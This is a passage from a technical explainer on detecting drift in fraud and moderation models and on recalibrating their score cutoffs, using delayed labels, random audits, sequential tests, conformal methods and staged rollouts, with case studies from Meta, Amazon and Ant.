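An alarm based on scores should trigger a check, not an automatic change to a cutoff. When blocks fall by 60%, a higher upper cutoff may make sense if fraud has become rarer, but not if fraudsters are evading the model. Pinto and colleagues give a similar example, in which a popular sale item calls for a less strict model, a fraud attack calls for a stricter one, and a broken data feed needs a software repair.

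| Alarm | What to check first | What to do if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unfamiliar input values | Recent software changes at the company and its shops | Repair the data feed and send affected payments to review until it works |
| Changed scores on the control set | Whether someone updated the model | Go back to the old model or choose cutoffs for the new one |
| Unusual volume in one band | Base-rate estimates from each band, then recent labels | Correct for a new base rate, or treat the change as a new tactic if the estimates or labels disagree |
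| Unusual volume in one segment | Recent labels from that segment | Send its uncertain payments to review until there are enough labels to reset the cutoffs |
| Higher estimated error rate in one band | Recent labels from that band | Recalibrate the scores, or retrain the model if their order has failed |
| High PSI or another overall distance | Which inputs, bands or segments changed | Follow the row for whatever changed |

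The checks should run from quickest to slowest. An engineer can rule out a broken data feed or a model update within an hour, while reviewers may need a day or more to label a sample. If the possible losses are too large to wait for the results, the company can send the affected payments to reviewers in the meantime. This is easier to undo than many wrongful blocks or approved frauds. However, a segment with 20,000 payments a week would increase the reviewers' workload by 65%, so the company may have to send only the largest payments.

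Retraining should usually come last. In Sandoval and Topcu's system, an alarm leads to an audit of newly labeled cases, which the operator uses to refit a small correction layer on top of the classifier. The operator retrains the classifier itself only if the refitted layer fails a test on separate labeled cases and the labeling budget runs out. Refitting the layer was enough in 79 of 100 simulated episodes of drift.

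## Checking a cutoff with delayed and sampled outcomes

The payment company can use score monitoring to decide where to look, but it needs labels to confirm that a cutoff has failed. It can avoid much of the usual wait for them by labeling a small random sample of its own decisions.

### Where labels come from

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, a 2021 paper by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com, describes two main sources of fraud labels. Investigators examine suspicious cases, which takes minutes to days. Reports from outside, such as a card issuer's notice of fraud, take days to weeks. A cardholder can also dispute a payment, and the bank may then take the money back from the merchant (a chargeback). The time limit for fraud disputes on Visa cards is 120 days, according to Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*.

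Both sources have gaps. Investigators miss well-hidden fraud, and some cardholders never notice it. A blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback, so it remains only suspected fraud unless someone investigates.

In moderation, labels come mainly from reviewers and from users' appeals. A reviewer can judge a post as soon as it reaches the front of the queue, so the delay is usually shorter. But the label is one reviewer's reading of a rule, and another may disagree.

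### Why recent payments look clean

*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long fraud labels took to reach the payment company Ant International for payments made in April and May 2026. The last two columns below apply its percentages to the 2,000 frauds that the invented company approves in an ordinary week.

| Age of the payments | Share of fraud reports received | Frauds known so far | Apparent fraud rate |
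|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 65.5% | 1,311 | 0.14% |
| 60 days | 85.7% | 1,714 | 0.18% |
| 90 days | 93.9% | 1,879 | 0.20% |
| 120 days | 98.3% | 1,966 | 0.20% |

The percentages are based only on reports received by late October, so the true shares may be slightly lower. They also leave out fraud that nobody ever reported.

If fraud triples, the company approves 6,000 frauds in a week. When a third of the reports have arrived, it knows of 2,000, so the week looks like an ordinary one whose reports have all arrived. The company should therefore compare weeks at the same age. After 30 days, the bad week shows a fraud rate of 0.42%, while an ordinary week shows 0.14%.

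The company can also divide the known frauds by the share of reports it expects to have received. For example, 1,311 / 0.655 gives about 2,000. This works only if the delay stays the same. At Ant, the 30-day share was 67% for April and 64% for May, which would change the estimate by only about 5%. But if fraudsters switch to small charges that cardholders notice later, the company will think fraud has fallen.

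Waiting for nearly all the reports avoids this problem, but the wait is long. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) says that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more. After 120 days, the measured error rate describes payments made 17 weeks earlier. If the fraud rate among approved payments can rise by up to 0.02 percentage points a week, as in the earlier example, and the measured rate is 0.21%, today's rate could be as high as 0.55%.

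### Auditing a random sample of each band

The most direct test of a cutoff is to label a random sample of this week's decisions in each automatic band. The sample should be random because complaints and reviewers' hunches lead to unusual cases. The company should mix the sampled payments into the normal review queue so that reviewers don't know what the system decided.

The company can detect a large fall in the precision of its blocks by auditing a small sample. Among 100 audited blocks, it should expect about 86 frauds if precision is still 85.8% and about 64 if precision has fallen to 64.4%. If it treats 76 or fewer frauds as a sign of trouble, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case. Smaller falls take more audits to detect, and the company would need about 500 for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 86% to 82%.

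Approved payments are much harder to audit because so few of them are fraud.

| | Old fraud rate (0.21%) | Tripled fraud (0.63%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected frauds in 1,000 audits | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of finding 5 or more | 6% | 75% |
| Expected frauds in 5,000 audits | 10 | 32 |
| Chance of finding 20 or more | under 1% | 99% |

With 1,000 audits, the company would miss a tripling of fraud a quarter of the time. With 5,000 it would almost always notice, but the audits would add 16% to the reviewers' weekly work. The precision of the estimate depends on how many frauds the audit finds. To measure the fraud rate to within about 20%, the company needs to find roughly 100 frauds, which would take about 48,000 audits at the old rate.

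Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when fraud is rare. If they wrongly call 0.5% of legitimate payments fraud, 5,000 audits produce about 25 false positives alongside the 10 real frauds. A second reviewer should therefore check every payment that the first one calls fraud, which adds only about 35 reviews.

Old labels require larger samples. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that at most 0.5% of approved payments are fraud. In the best case, where the audit finds no fraud at all, Deng gives the smallest sufficient sample as

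audits needed = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − (limit − allowance for change))

The company needs 598 audits if the labels are completely fresh. If the labels are 17 weeks old, the allowance is 0.34 points and the company needs 1,871 audits. At 25 weeks the allowance equals the limit, so no sample is large enough.

More auditing can reduce the total number of cases people review. Deng simulated a system that sends payments to reviewers when it lacks enough evidence to decide them automatically. On a public dataset of online payments with a three-day label delay, people had to review 27.0% of payments when the system audited 5% of them. The total fell to 23.2% at a 10% audit rate, because the system could automate more decisions, but rose to 37.6% at a 30% rate.

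Investigators can't always establish whether a blocked payment was fraud. Tax and colleagues describe a more reliable but more expensive method, in which the company approves a random control group of payments whatever their scores. If the company released 100 random blocked payments in an ordinary week, about 86 frauds would go through, and it would have to wait for disputes to identify them.

Ant ran a larger version of this test on payments to small merchants. For eight weeks, three models scored payments without blocking any. The 0.5% of payments that the older model scored highest contained 7.4% of the risky payments, and the new model's top 0.5% contained 29.8%. If Ant had blocked those payments, it could not have measured these shares from chargebacks.

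### Getting more from fewer labels

The company can audit some kinds of payment more often than others, as long as every payment has a known chance of selection. It then weights each result by one divided by that chance.

Suppose 40,000 approved payments score between 0.01 and 0.02 and include 520 frauds, while the other 922,300 include 1,480. The company audits 2,500 from each group and finds about 33 frauds near the cutoff and 4 further away. Without weights, the estimated fraud rate would be 37 in 5,000, or 0.74%. Weighting each audited payment by the number of payments it represents, 16 near the cutoff and 369 further away, gives an estimate of about 2,000 frauds, or 0.21% of approved payments.

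The extra audits near the cutoff help the company decide whether to move it, since a simple random sample of 5,000 would find only about three frauds there. But the uneven sample gives a less precise estimate of the fraud rate for the whole band, because three-quarters of that estimate depends on four frauds. Even the best split, with about 550 audits near the cutoff, reduces the typical error by only 6%. The company also needs audits far from the cutoff to catch fraudsters who have learned to get very low scores.

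Large payments may deserve extra audits too. Among the automatically approved payments in a European card data set that Deng studied, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the number of payments.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer another way to save labels. An operator uses a model to predict the outcome of every case, then uses the audited cases to correct the model's average error:

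estimate = average prediction for all cases − average of (prediction − outcome) in the audit

Suppose fraud has become rarer, and the company runs a slower, more thorough model on all 2,797 blocked payments. The model flags 80% of them as fraud. Among 100 blocked payments that were audited, it flags 81, but investigators confirm only 65 as fraud. The model's rate is 16 percentage points too high in the audited sample, so subtracting 16 points from 80% gives an estimate that 64% of all blocked payments are fraud.

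The 95% margin of error depends on how much the model's errors vary:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of errors / audits + variance of predictions / all cases)

If all 16 disagreements are legitimate payments that the model classified as fraud, the margin is 7.3 points, compared with 9.3 for the audit alone. The company would need about 160 ordinary audits to get the same precision. The fraud score would hardly help, because all blocked payments score between 0.80 and 1.

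The correction works even if the model is poor, but the audited cases must come from the same population as the rest. Suppose the company used an audit from four months ago, when the model called 88 of 100 blocks fraud and investigators confirmed 86. It would subtract only 2 points and report a precision of 78% instead of 64%. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some forms of population change, but the company would have to know which form has occurred.

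### Testing every day without extra false alarms

A company that audits payments every day will want to check the results every day, but with an ordinary statistical test, each check is another chance of a false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard method set to a 10% error rate. It stayed within that rate when they checked once, but quickly exceeded it when they checked repeatedly as data arrived.

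They propose a sequential test, which allows a check after every label. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on current error rate > upper bound on old error rate + tolerated increase

The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses, however often the operator checks.

In many of their simulations, the fastest tests used bounds based on betting. In a simple version, the company tolerates wrongful blocks up to 20% of the total and starts with an imaginary stake of $1. It multiplies the stake by 1.8 for every audited block that was wrongful and by 0.8 for every correct one. If exactly 20% are wrongful, the average multiplier is

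0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

Because this is a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The company can therefore raise an alarm at $20 and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. If 36% of blocks are wrongful, the stake takes about 50 audits on average to reach $20, or half a week at 100 audits a week.

A long run of good results delays the alarm. After 100 audits at the ordinary error rate of 14%, the stake is typically worth a small fraction of a cent, and a later failure would take about 210 audits to detect. The company can avoid this delay by starting a new $1 stake every week and raising an alarm when any stake reaches $20. False alarms would then come at least 20 weeks apart on average.

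This test ignores harmless changes, unlike a test for any change in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, and only moving the digits off-center consistently set off the alarm. Blurring made the digits look worse to people but reduced the model's accuracy less.

The test also works with batches of delayed labels, but an alarm then applies to the weeks when those payments took place. The company has to wait until each batch is complete before adding it to the test. If it added frauds as soon as cardholders reported them, but honest payments only after the dispute period, the error rate would look too high.

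*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a sequential test with prediction-powered inference, using one labeled case and 15 unlabeled ones at each step. In one experiment, images gradually became noisier, and the error rate passed its limit at step 600. The combined test raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for labels alone, and a monitor without labels never raised one. For a language model answering questions, the error rate passed its limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 for the combined test and step 530 for labels alone. Adding predictions saved a modest but useful 30 to 40 labels.

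*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) presents a method that runs a sequential test on every candidate cutoff and marks those that break the error limit. An operator can then see which cutoffs are still usable.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates a change in the number of events from a change in what the scores mean. It studies models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, but the relationship between scores and early repayment may stay the same. Xu's test takes the number of early repayments each month as given and checks only whether the loans repaid early were the ones the scores predicted.

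For a model left unchanged after 2015, a separate test of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018. The test of the scores' meaning raised one in April 2018, because a given difference in score had come to imply a smaller difference in risk. In simulations where the scores' meaning did not change, that test raised an alarm in fewer than 2% of runs. A payment company could also distinguish these two changes, since a simple base-rate correction is appropriate only when the overall level changes.

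### What appeals can show

Appeals are an unreliable audit of a platform's removals because users choose which decisions to appeal. Some people who broke the rules appeal, and many who did nothing wrong don't. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a month, and users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the correct ones. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the appeal reviewers make no mistakes.

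| | Ordinary month | Wrongful removals double | Appealing becomes easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 45 | 40 | 90 |
| Successful appeals, as a share of removals | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Successful appeals, as a share of appeals | 31% | 50% | 31% |

In the ordinary month, 10% of removals are wrong, but neither percentage at the bottom of the table is close to that figure. Real appeal reviewers may also be reluctant to overrule the first decision, which would lower both percentages.

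A rise in reversals can still be an early warning. If the platform's rules and appeal process haven't changed, and reversals rise as a share of both removals and appeals, wrongful removals have probably become more common. The platform can also use a burst of reversals involving one phrase or rule to decide which removals to audit first. It can then measure the error rate with random audits.

A fall in reversals is weaker evidence of improvement, because reversals also fall when a platform has too few staff to hear appeals, as happened in 2020. Appeals against removals also can't reveal violations the platform missed, because those posts were never removed.

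## Recalibrating scores and moving cutoffs

Once audits or disputes confirm that a cutoff has failed, the company has to choose a repair, which can range from changing one number to building a new model. Larger repairs need more labels. The company should use the smallest repair that fits the evidence.

| Remedy | Evidence that supports it | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores for a new base rate | All bands give the same estimate of the base rate, and confirmed frauds score as they used to | New tactics |
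| Refit the map from scores to probabilities | Fraud rates no longer match the scores but still rise with them | Scores in the wrong order |
| Move the cutoff | Scores match outcomes, but costs, rules or review capacity have changed | Inaccurate scores |
| Retrain the model | Higher scores no longer mean higher risk, and there are enough recent labels | Tactics missing from the labels |
| Send more cases to reviewers | Errors are expensive and nobody yet knows the cause | A shortage of reviewers |

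During an attack, sending cases to reviewers may have to come first.

### Choosing the smallest repair

Recent labels can rule out the base-rate correction. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) points out that label shift leaves AUC unchanged, so if AUC has fallen by more than chance would explain, something other than the base rate has changed. In credit, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) likewise treats a changed default rate as one possible cause to test.

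Knowing the new base rate is not enough to correct the scores. Lenders often have a good estimate of how many borrowers will default but don't know which ones, and Tasche shows that many corrections can match the same total. In the week when fraud fell to 0.3%, the payment company's scores averaged 0.62%. The company could multiply every score by 0.48, which turns 0.80 into 0.39, or correct the odds, which turns 0.80 into 0.54. Both methods give an average of 0.30%, but only the second is right under label shift.

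A company may need new cutoffs even when its scores are accurate, because moderation rules differ between countries and products. Platforms often buy separate scores for things like weapons or rude gestures. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Lew and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that searches for the combination of cutoffs that best fits a new policy, without relabeling the data and retraining a model for each change.

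The best evidence for trying small adjustments first comes from medicine. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) compared ways of making quarterly updates, from 2010 to 2015, to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Without updates, the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.118. Adjusting one or two of the model's numbers each quarter lowered it to 0.113, while refitting all 15 on the latest quarter left it at 0.118 and reduced AUC from 0.603 to 0.570. Full refits matched the smaller adjustments only when they used eight quarters of data.

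Each quarter had only about 456 patients and 60 deaths. A payment company with thousands of confirmed frauds can retrain sooner, but it may have only a few dozen examples of a new tactic.

Analysts can use a statistical test to choose the size of the update. The procedure in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* compares the old model with a full refit, then with simpler updates. In the transplant data, a similar procedure made half as many updates, but with one quarter of data it did worse than adjusting one number every time.

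### Three ways to refit scores

Platt scaling and temperature scaling both work with the log-odds of a score s, which are z = ln(s / (1 − s)). A score of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to recent labels:

new probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The number a stretches or compresses the differences between scores, and b raises or lowers all the scores. If a is 1, the formula multiplies all odds by the same factor, as the base-rate correction does.

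Temperature scaling fits only one number, T:

new probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(z / T))

Setting T above 1 pulls scores toward 0.5. With T = 2, for example, 0.80 becomes 0.67 and 0.20 becomes 0.33. A score of 0.50 never changes, so this method suits a model that is too confident in both directions. It can't correct a fraud model whose scores are all too high.

Isotonic regression fits a curve g that can take any shape as long as it never falls. It chooses the curve that minimizes

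Σ (outcome − g(score))²

where the outcome is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. Suppose the company labels 20 payments at each of three scores, 0.81, 0.83 and 0.85, and finds 12, 10 and 14 frauds. The rates are 60%, 50% and 70%, so the first two are in the wrong order. Isotonic regression pools them and assigns 55% to both, leaving the third at 70%.

Methods with fewer parameters need fewer labels. Platt scaling can work with a few hundred if they cover the scores that matter, while isotonic regression needs many labels around every score where the company wants a reliable probability. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) says both typically need a separate set of labeled cases 20–50% as large as the training set. For a company that trains on millions of payments, the number of labels near each cutoff is a more useful guide than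 that percentage.

All three methods assume that future cases will resemble the labeled ones, as *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) notes. If the odds of fraud halve after the company refits its scores, a case with a refitted probability of 0.80 will have only a 0.67 probability of being fraud. A company with many old labels and few new ones can fit the map on the old labels and correct it for the new base rate, as *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) does, though this again requires label shift.

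### A refit that moves the cutoff

In the earlier example of a value failure, the payment company's high scores were too high but still in the right order. Suppose the company labels 100 recent payments at each of three scores and fits Platt scaling to the results. The best fit is a = 1.09 and b = −1.29.

| Old score | Frauds among 100 payments | Refitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 25 | 0.25 |
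| 0.83 | 60 | 0.61 |
| 0.94 | 85 | 0.85 |

To find the new upper cutoff, the company looks for the old score that now means 0.80. A probability of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39, so the old log-odds must be

(1.39 + 1.29) / 1.09 = 2.46

which is a score of 0.92. As with a base-rate correction, the company can either raise the cutoff to 0.92 or refit every score.

Refitting every score would be a mistake here, because all the labels came from payments scored above 0.50. The formula would turn an old score of 0.02 into 0.004, and payments with old scores up to about 0.08 would fall below the lower cutoff. The company would then approve without review most of the 27,000 payments scored between 0.02 and 0.10, even though their scores were accurate and 4% of them were fraud. It should either label payments near the lower cutoff too or apply the new formula only to high scores.

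A single map can also be wrong for particular segments, such as individual countries. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that refits scores using other features of each case in addition to its score. The system trains a series of small decision trees to find groups of cases whose scores are wrong, corrects those scores, and repeats the process on the results. Unlike the three simpler methods, it can move one case above another that had the same score.

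Meta tested the system on 27 live models that already used Platt scaling, and it did significantly better on 24 of them. On a second platform, it reduced calibration error for 86% of 120 models. But in the worst tenth of cases, calibration error rose by at least 7.6%. The engineers examined some of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in the data setup, such as fitting on one population and testing on another. The system leaves a model unchanged if the first round of corrections fails to improve predictions on held-out cases.

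### Fixing a probability or a share of cases

A company can define its upper cutoff as a probability, such as 0.80, or as a share of cases, such as the riskiest 0.7% of payments. The table compares the two for the same million payments when fraud falls or rises. The fixed score of 0.80 is not corrected for the change in fraud, and the fixed share is the exact share the company blocks in an ordinary week.

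| | Fraud at 0.3% | Fraud at 1% | Fraud at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score: payments blocked | 2,797 | 6,990 | 18,970 |
| Fixed score: frauds blocked | 1,800 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Fixed score: precision | 64% | 86% | 95% |
| Fixed share: payments blocked | 6,990 | 6,990 | 6,990 |
| Fixed share: frauds blocked | about 2,100 | 6,000 | about 6,800 |
| Fixed share: precision | about 30% | 86% | about 97% |

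When fraud becomes rare, the fixed share makes the company block about 4,900 honest customers to reach its quota. When fraud triples, the company stops less than a quarter of the frauds. Because the number of blocks never changes, the company can't use the daily count to notice either problem. If it blocked at a fixed probability of fraud instead, it would correct the scores for the new base rate, and the number of blocks would vary even more than with the uncorrected score.

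A fixed share makes more sense for a review queue, because reviewers can handle only so many cases. It also works if a vendor rescales its scores without changing their order. But if a sale doubles the number of payments, the queue doubles too, so a company with a fixed number of reviewers should set a number of cases instead. The company should still record the lowest score sent to review each day. If that score rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the company is approving riskier payments to keep the queue the same length.

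### Adjusting after every label

Some methods adjust the cutoff continually, so no one has to notice a failure first. The best known is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It builds on conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible labels. A fraud system could approve or block a payment automatically if the set contains exactly one label, and send it to a reviewer otherwise.

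The operator chooses a target error rate α, the share of cases whose true label may be missing from the set. The system works with its own level, αₜ, and changes it after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the true label was missing and 0 if it was in the set, and γ is the step size. Lowering αₜ makes the system keep more labels, which usually sends more cases to review. With a target of 0.10 and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, three steps could go like this:

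| Case | Level | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | Error | 0.1000 + 0.005 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | Correct | 0.0955 + 0.005 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | Correct | 0.0960 + 0.005 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.0965 |

It takes nine correct cases to undo the effect of one error, so the level stays steady when one case in ten is wrong. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T cases

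|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

In this example the limit is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases. The proof requires no assumptions about how the cases change, because the method can always send every case to a reviewer. It does this when αₜ drops below zero, at which point it treats every label as plausible. A company with too few reviewers to handle every case doesn't get the guarantee.

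Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility with a target of 90% coverage. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed version fell far short of that target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed close to it.

The guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. A month with few errors can balance a week with many. The average can also look fine while many of the payment company's blocks are mistaken, because approvals far outnumber blocks.

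### Late and missing labels

The basic method needs each label before the next decision, but payment disputes take months. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) proves that the limit on the average error grows in proportion to the delay. With a delay of ten cases, the limit after 10,000 cases rises from 1.8 points to 18.

A version that moves the cutoff directly does better, because the delay adds to the limit instead of multiplying it. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives the added amount as (d + 1) / T, where d is the longest delay, counted in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. But if the payment company waits 17 weeks for labels, about 17 million decisions are pending at any time. After a year, or 52 million payments, the limit would still be 33 percentage points.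 Actual errors may be much smaller, but the guarantee is useless to a company that wants fewer than 0.5% of its approved payments to be fraud.

El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the delay in getting labels with how long conditions persist. In their simplest simulations, the correlation remaining between old and new errors is e^−r, where r is the delay divided by the memory of the process. If fraud patterns have a memory of four weeks and labels take eight, r is 2 and only 14% of the correlation remains. The ratio was less informative when conditions switched between distinct states.

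Missing labels are a separate problem. Wang and Simeone's method is for an operator that can follow up only a few cases at a time. It chooses those cases at random and gives each label it receives more weight to make up for the missing ones. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers systems that learn the true label only if it was in the prediction set. It doesn't assume, as a 2025 method by Ge and colleagues did, that the cases all come from one unchanging population.

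*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to fraud screening. The system gets labels only for cases it sends to a person or a stronger model, so it gets no feedback on whether its automatic decisions were right. The method sends a random sample of cases for labeling and uses the labels to estimate how every possible cutoff would have performed. For a stream of T cases, it samples a share of T^−1/3. With a million payments, that is 1%, or 10,000 payments, which would add a third to the reviewers' work.

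Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing the sample more cleverly can't improve the worst-case guarantee. However, they assume that an adversary fixes the whole stream of cases in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover fraudsters who watch what gets through and adapt.

### Meta's review queue and Amazon's FraudFox

Meta has published one of the most detailed accounts of continual recalibration in practice. Avadhanula and colleagues worked with many models that each scored posts for one kind of violation, but the scores were not comparable. Their system multiplies each model's score by a factor that reflects how severe the violations were in similar posts that model had flagged, then ranks the post by its highest result. Suppose a hate-speech model gives a post 0.9 and has a factor of 0.5, while a nudity model gives it 0.6 and has a factor of 0.9. The results are 0.45 and 0.54, so the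 system ranks the post using 0.54.

Meta learns the true severity of a post only when someone reviews it. A model with a low factor would therefore send few posts to reviewers, leaving little evidence of whether it had improved. To prevent this, the system adds a bonus to factors whose estimates are uncertain. This is a bandit method, which balances trying uncertain options against using good ones, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. The system updates the factors every five minutes and gives less weight to older posts.

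In a 12-day test in August 2021, the bandit raised the value of reviewed posts by 13%, on a Meta measure based on severity and expected views. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could have been very small. Meta estimated that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the bandit. The test covered only the order of the review queue, so it doesn't show that automatic removals would be safe with cutoffs that change every five minutes.

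Amazon's *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) uses a similar idea for online orders. It combines several fraud indicators into one score and adjusts the weight of each indicator after every new label. It does this with a Kalman filter, which makes larger adjustments when the current weights are less certain. A forgetting parameter makes recent orders count for more.

FraudFox also gives extra weight to orders close to the cutoff, where frauds tend to bunch:

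weight = βe^(−αD)

where D is the distance from the cutoff and α and β are settings. With β = 1 and α = 10, an order at the cutoff has a weight of 1, and one at a distance of 0.3 has a weight of 0.05.

The cutoff depends on the value of the order. FraudFox approves an order worth v if its fraud probability is below

(c + f + mv) / ((m + d)v + f)

where c is the cost of an investigation, f is the cost of annoying an honest customer, m is the profit margin, and d is the share of the order's value lost to a fraud. If an investigation costs $5, annoyance costs $20, the margin is 10% and the loss is 90%, the cutoff is 0.43 for a $50 order and 0.14 for a $500 order. The formula assumes that Amazon earns nothing from an honest order it investigates, so a company whose customers usually wait for the review should set lower cutoffs.

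FraudFox also prepares several versions that make different trade-offs between the number of investigations and the amount of fraud caught. If Amazon has fewer investigators next month, it can switch to a version that needs fewer.

The published evidence for FraudFox is thin. Butler and colleagues chart a fall in fraud losses after launch but give no figures. In a synthetic test, they swapped a nearly perfect indicator with a nearly useless one. FraudFox recovered, and did so faster with the forgetting parameter. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) also relies on simulations for its evidence that feedback helps moderation after a sudden surge of harmful posts.

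### How updates can make things worse

Refitting on reviewed cases alone can badly distort the scores, an error that random audits avoid. The company approves about 40,000 payments a week that score between 0.01 and 0.02, and 1.3% of them are fraud. Suppose reviewers check only the 1,000 that cardholders complained about and confirm 300 frauds. A refit on those labels would raise the estimated fraud probability for the whole group to 30% and send all 40,000 payments to review.

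Frequent updates also respond to chance variation in the labels. In the refit with 300 labels, chance alone could have put the new cutoff anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.94. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports that, in simulations with a constant death rate, the updated models were less well calibrated than the model that was never updated. The company can test each update on labels that were not used for fitting and adopt it only if it improves predictions.

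Attackers can plant cases to influence a refit. In an ordinary week, 380 of the 710 payments scored between 0.40 and 0.80 are fraud, or 53.5%. If fraudsters use their own cards to make 300 harmless purchases that score in this range, the observed fraud rate falls to 38%, and a refit would lower the scores of real frauds too. FraudFox gives extra weight to orders near the cutoff, which could make planted cases more effective. A company can limit how much any one card, device or group of new accounts counts in a refit.

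A system that quickly reduces the weight of old cases will also lose what it learned from old attacks. If a case loses 1% of its remaining weight every hour, it has 18% left after a week and less than 0.1% after a month. A tactic that returns every December would then look new each time. The company can keep a permanent collection of past attacks and check that the system still catches them after every update.

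Late labels can also make a cutoff swing back and forth. Suppose the right cutoff is 0.84, the current one is 0.80, and labels take eight weeks to arrive. The company raises the cutoff by 0.02 each week as long as its labels show too many wrongful blocks. The cutoff reaches 0.84 after two weeks, but the labels still describe payments from before the first change, so the company keeps raising it until it reaches 0.96 after eight weeks. When the labels show that the company is blocking too little fraud, it may lower the cutoff too far. Gibbs and Candès warn that large steps cause similar swings even without a delay. The safest rule is to wait for labels from after one change before making the next, and to use fresh audits to shorten the wait.

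### Releasing a change in stages

Suppose the payment company wants to raise its upper cutoff from 0.80 to 0.92 after the refit. It should first run a replay, applying the new cutoff to past payments whose outcomes it knows, including the collection of old attacks. Meta chose the settings for its bandit by replaying the last 30 days of data. A replay shows how many payments would change bands, but the company needs audit labels to tell which of the blocked ones were fraudulent. A replay also can't show how fraudsters will respond.

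The next step is a week-long shadow run, in which the new version scores live payments while the old one still makes all the decisions. This reveals technical faults, such as a data field that arrives too late, and checks the expected workload for reviewers against current traffic. In this example, the new cutoff would send them at least 5,190 more payments a week, an increase of 17%. If they can't handle the increase, the company has to solve this before releasing the new version.

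The company can then release the change to 5% of cards. It should assign each card, rather than each payment, to the old or new version, so that a retried payment gets the same treatment as the first attempt. Comparing the two groups in the same week removes the effect of seasons and sales. One of Meta's platforms works this way and promotes a new model only if it does significantly better than the current one.

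The company should write down its rollback rule before the release so that nobody argues about it during an attack. In the 5% group, reviewers would see about 260 payments a week that score between 0.80 and 0.90. If the refit is right, about 60% of them are fraud. The company could return to the old cutoff if the fraud share exceeds 70%, which would rarely happen by chance, or if the review queue passes a set length. To switch back quickly, it should store the model, the score map and the cutoffs as one version and record that version with every decision.

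If the first week goes well, the company can expand the release to 25% of cards and then to nearly all of them. It should keep a small group of cards on the old version until disputes have arrived for payments under both versions. In an emergency, it can skip the early stages if the change only sends more payments to reviewers, but not if it approves or blocks more payments automatically.

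## Handling a sudden shock: fraud, credit and moderation models in 2020

A staged release takes weeks, and conditions sometimes change faster. When Covid-19 lockdowns began in March 2020, honest shoppers started behaving in ways that fraud models treated as suspicious. Relief programs let borrowers pause loan payments without harming their credit records. Social media platforms sent human reviewers home and had to decide how much more moderation to automate.

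### When honest customers look like fraudsters

American Express had a new fraud model almost ready in February 2020. Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* describes a sequence of more than 1,000 decision trees that gives each payment a probability of fraud. If the probability is above a cutoff, Amex declines the card and texts the customer to ask whether the purchase was genuine.

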